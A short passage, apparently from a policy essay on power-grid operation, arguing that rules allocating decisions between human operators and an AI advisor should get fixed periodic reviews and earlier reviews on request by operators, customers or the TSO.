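A slow procedure can also keep a harmful rule in place. If operators are causing outages by refusing good advice, every month of delay brings more outages. A fixed review every few years would help, as would giving operators, customers and the TSO the right to request one sooner. Reviewers should be as free to return a decision to people as to give one to the AI.
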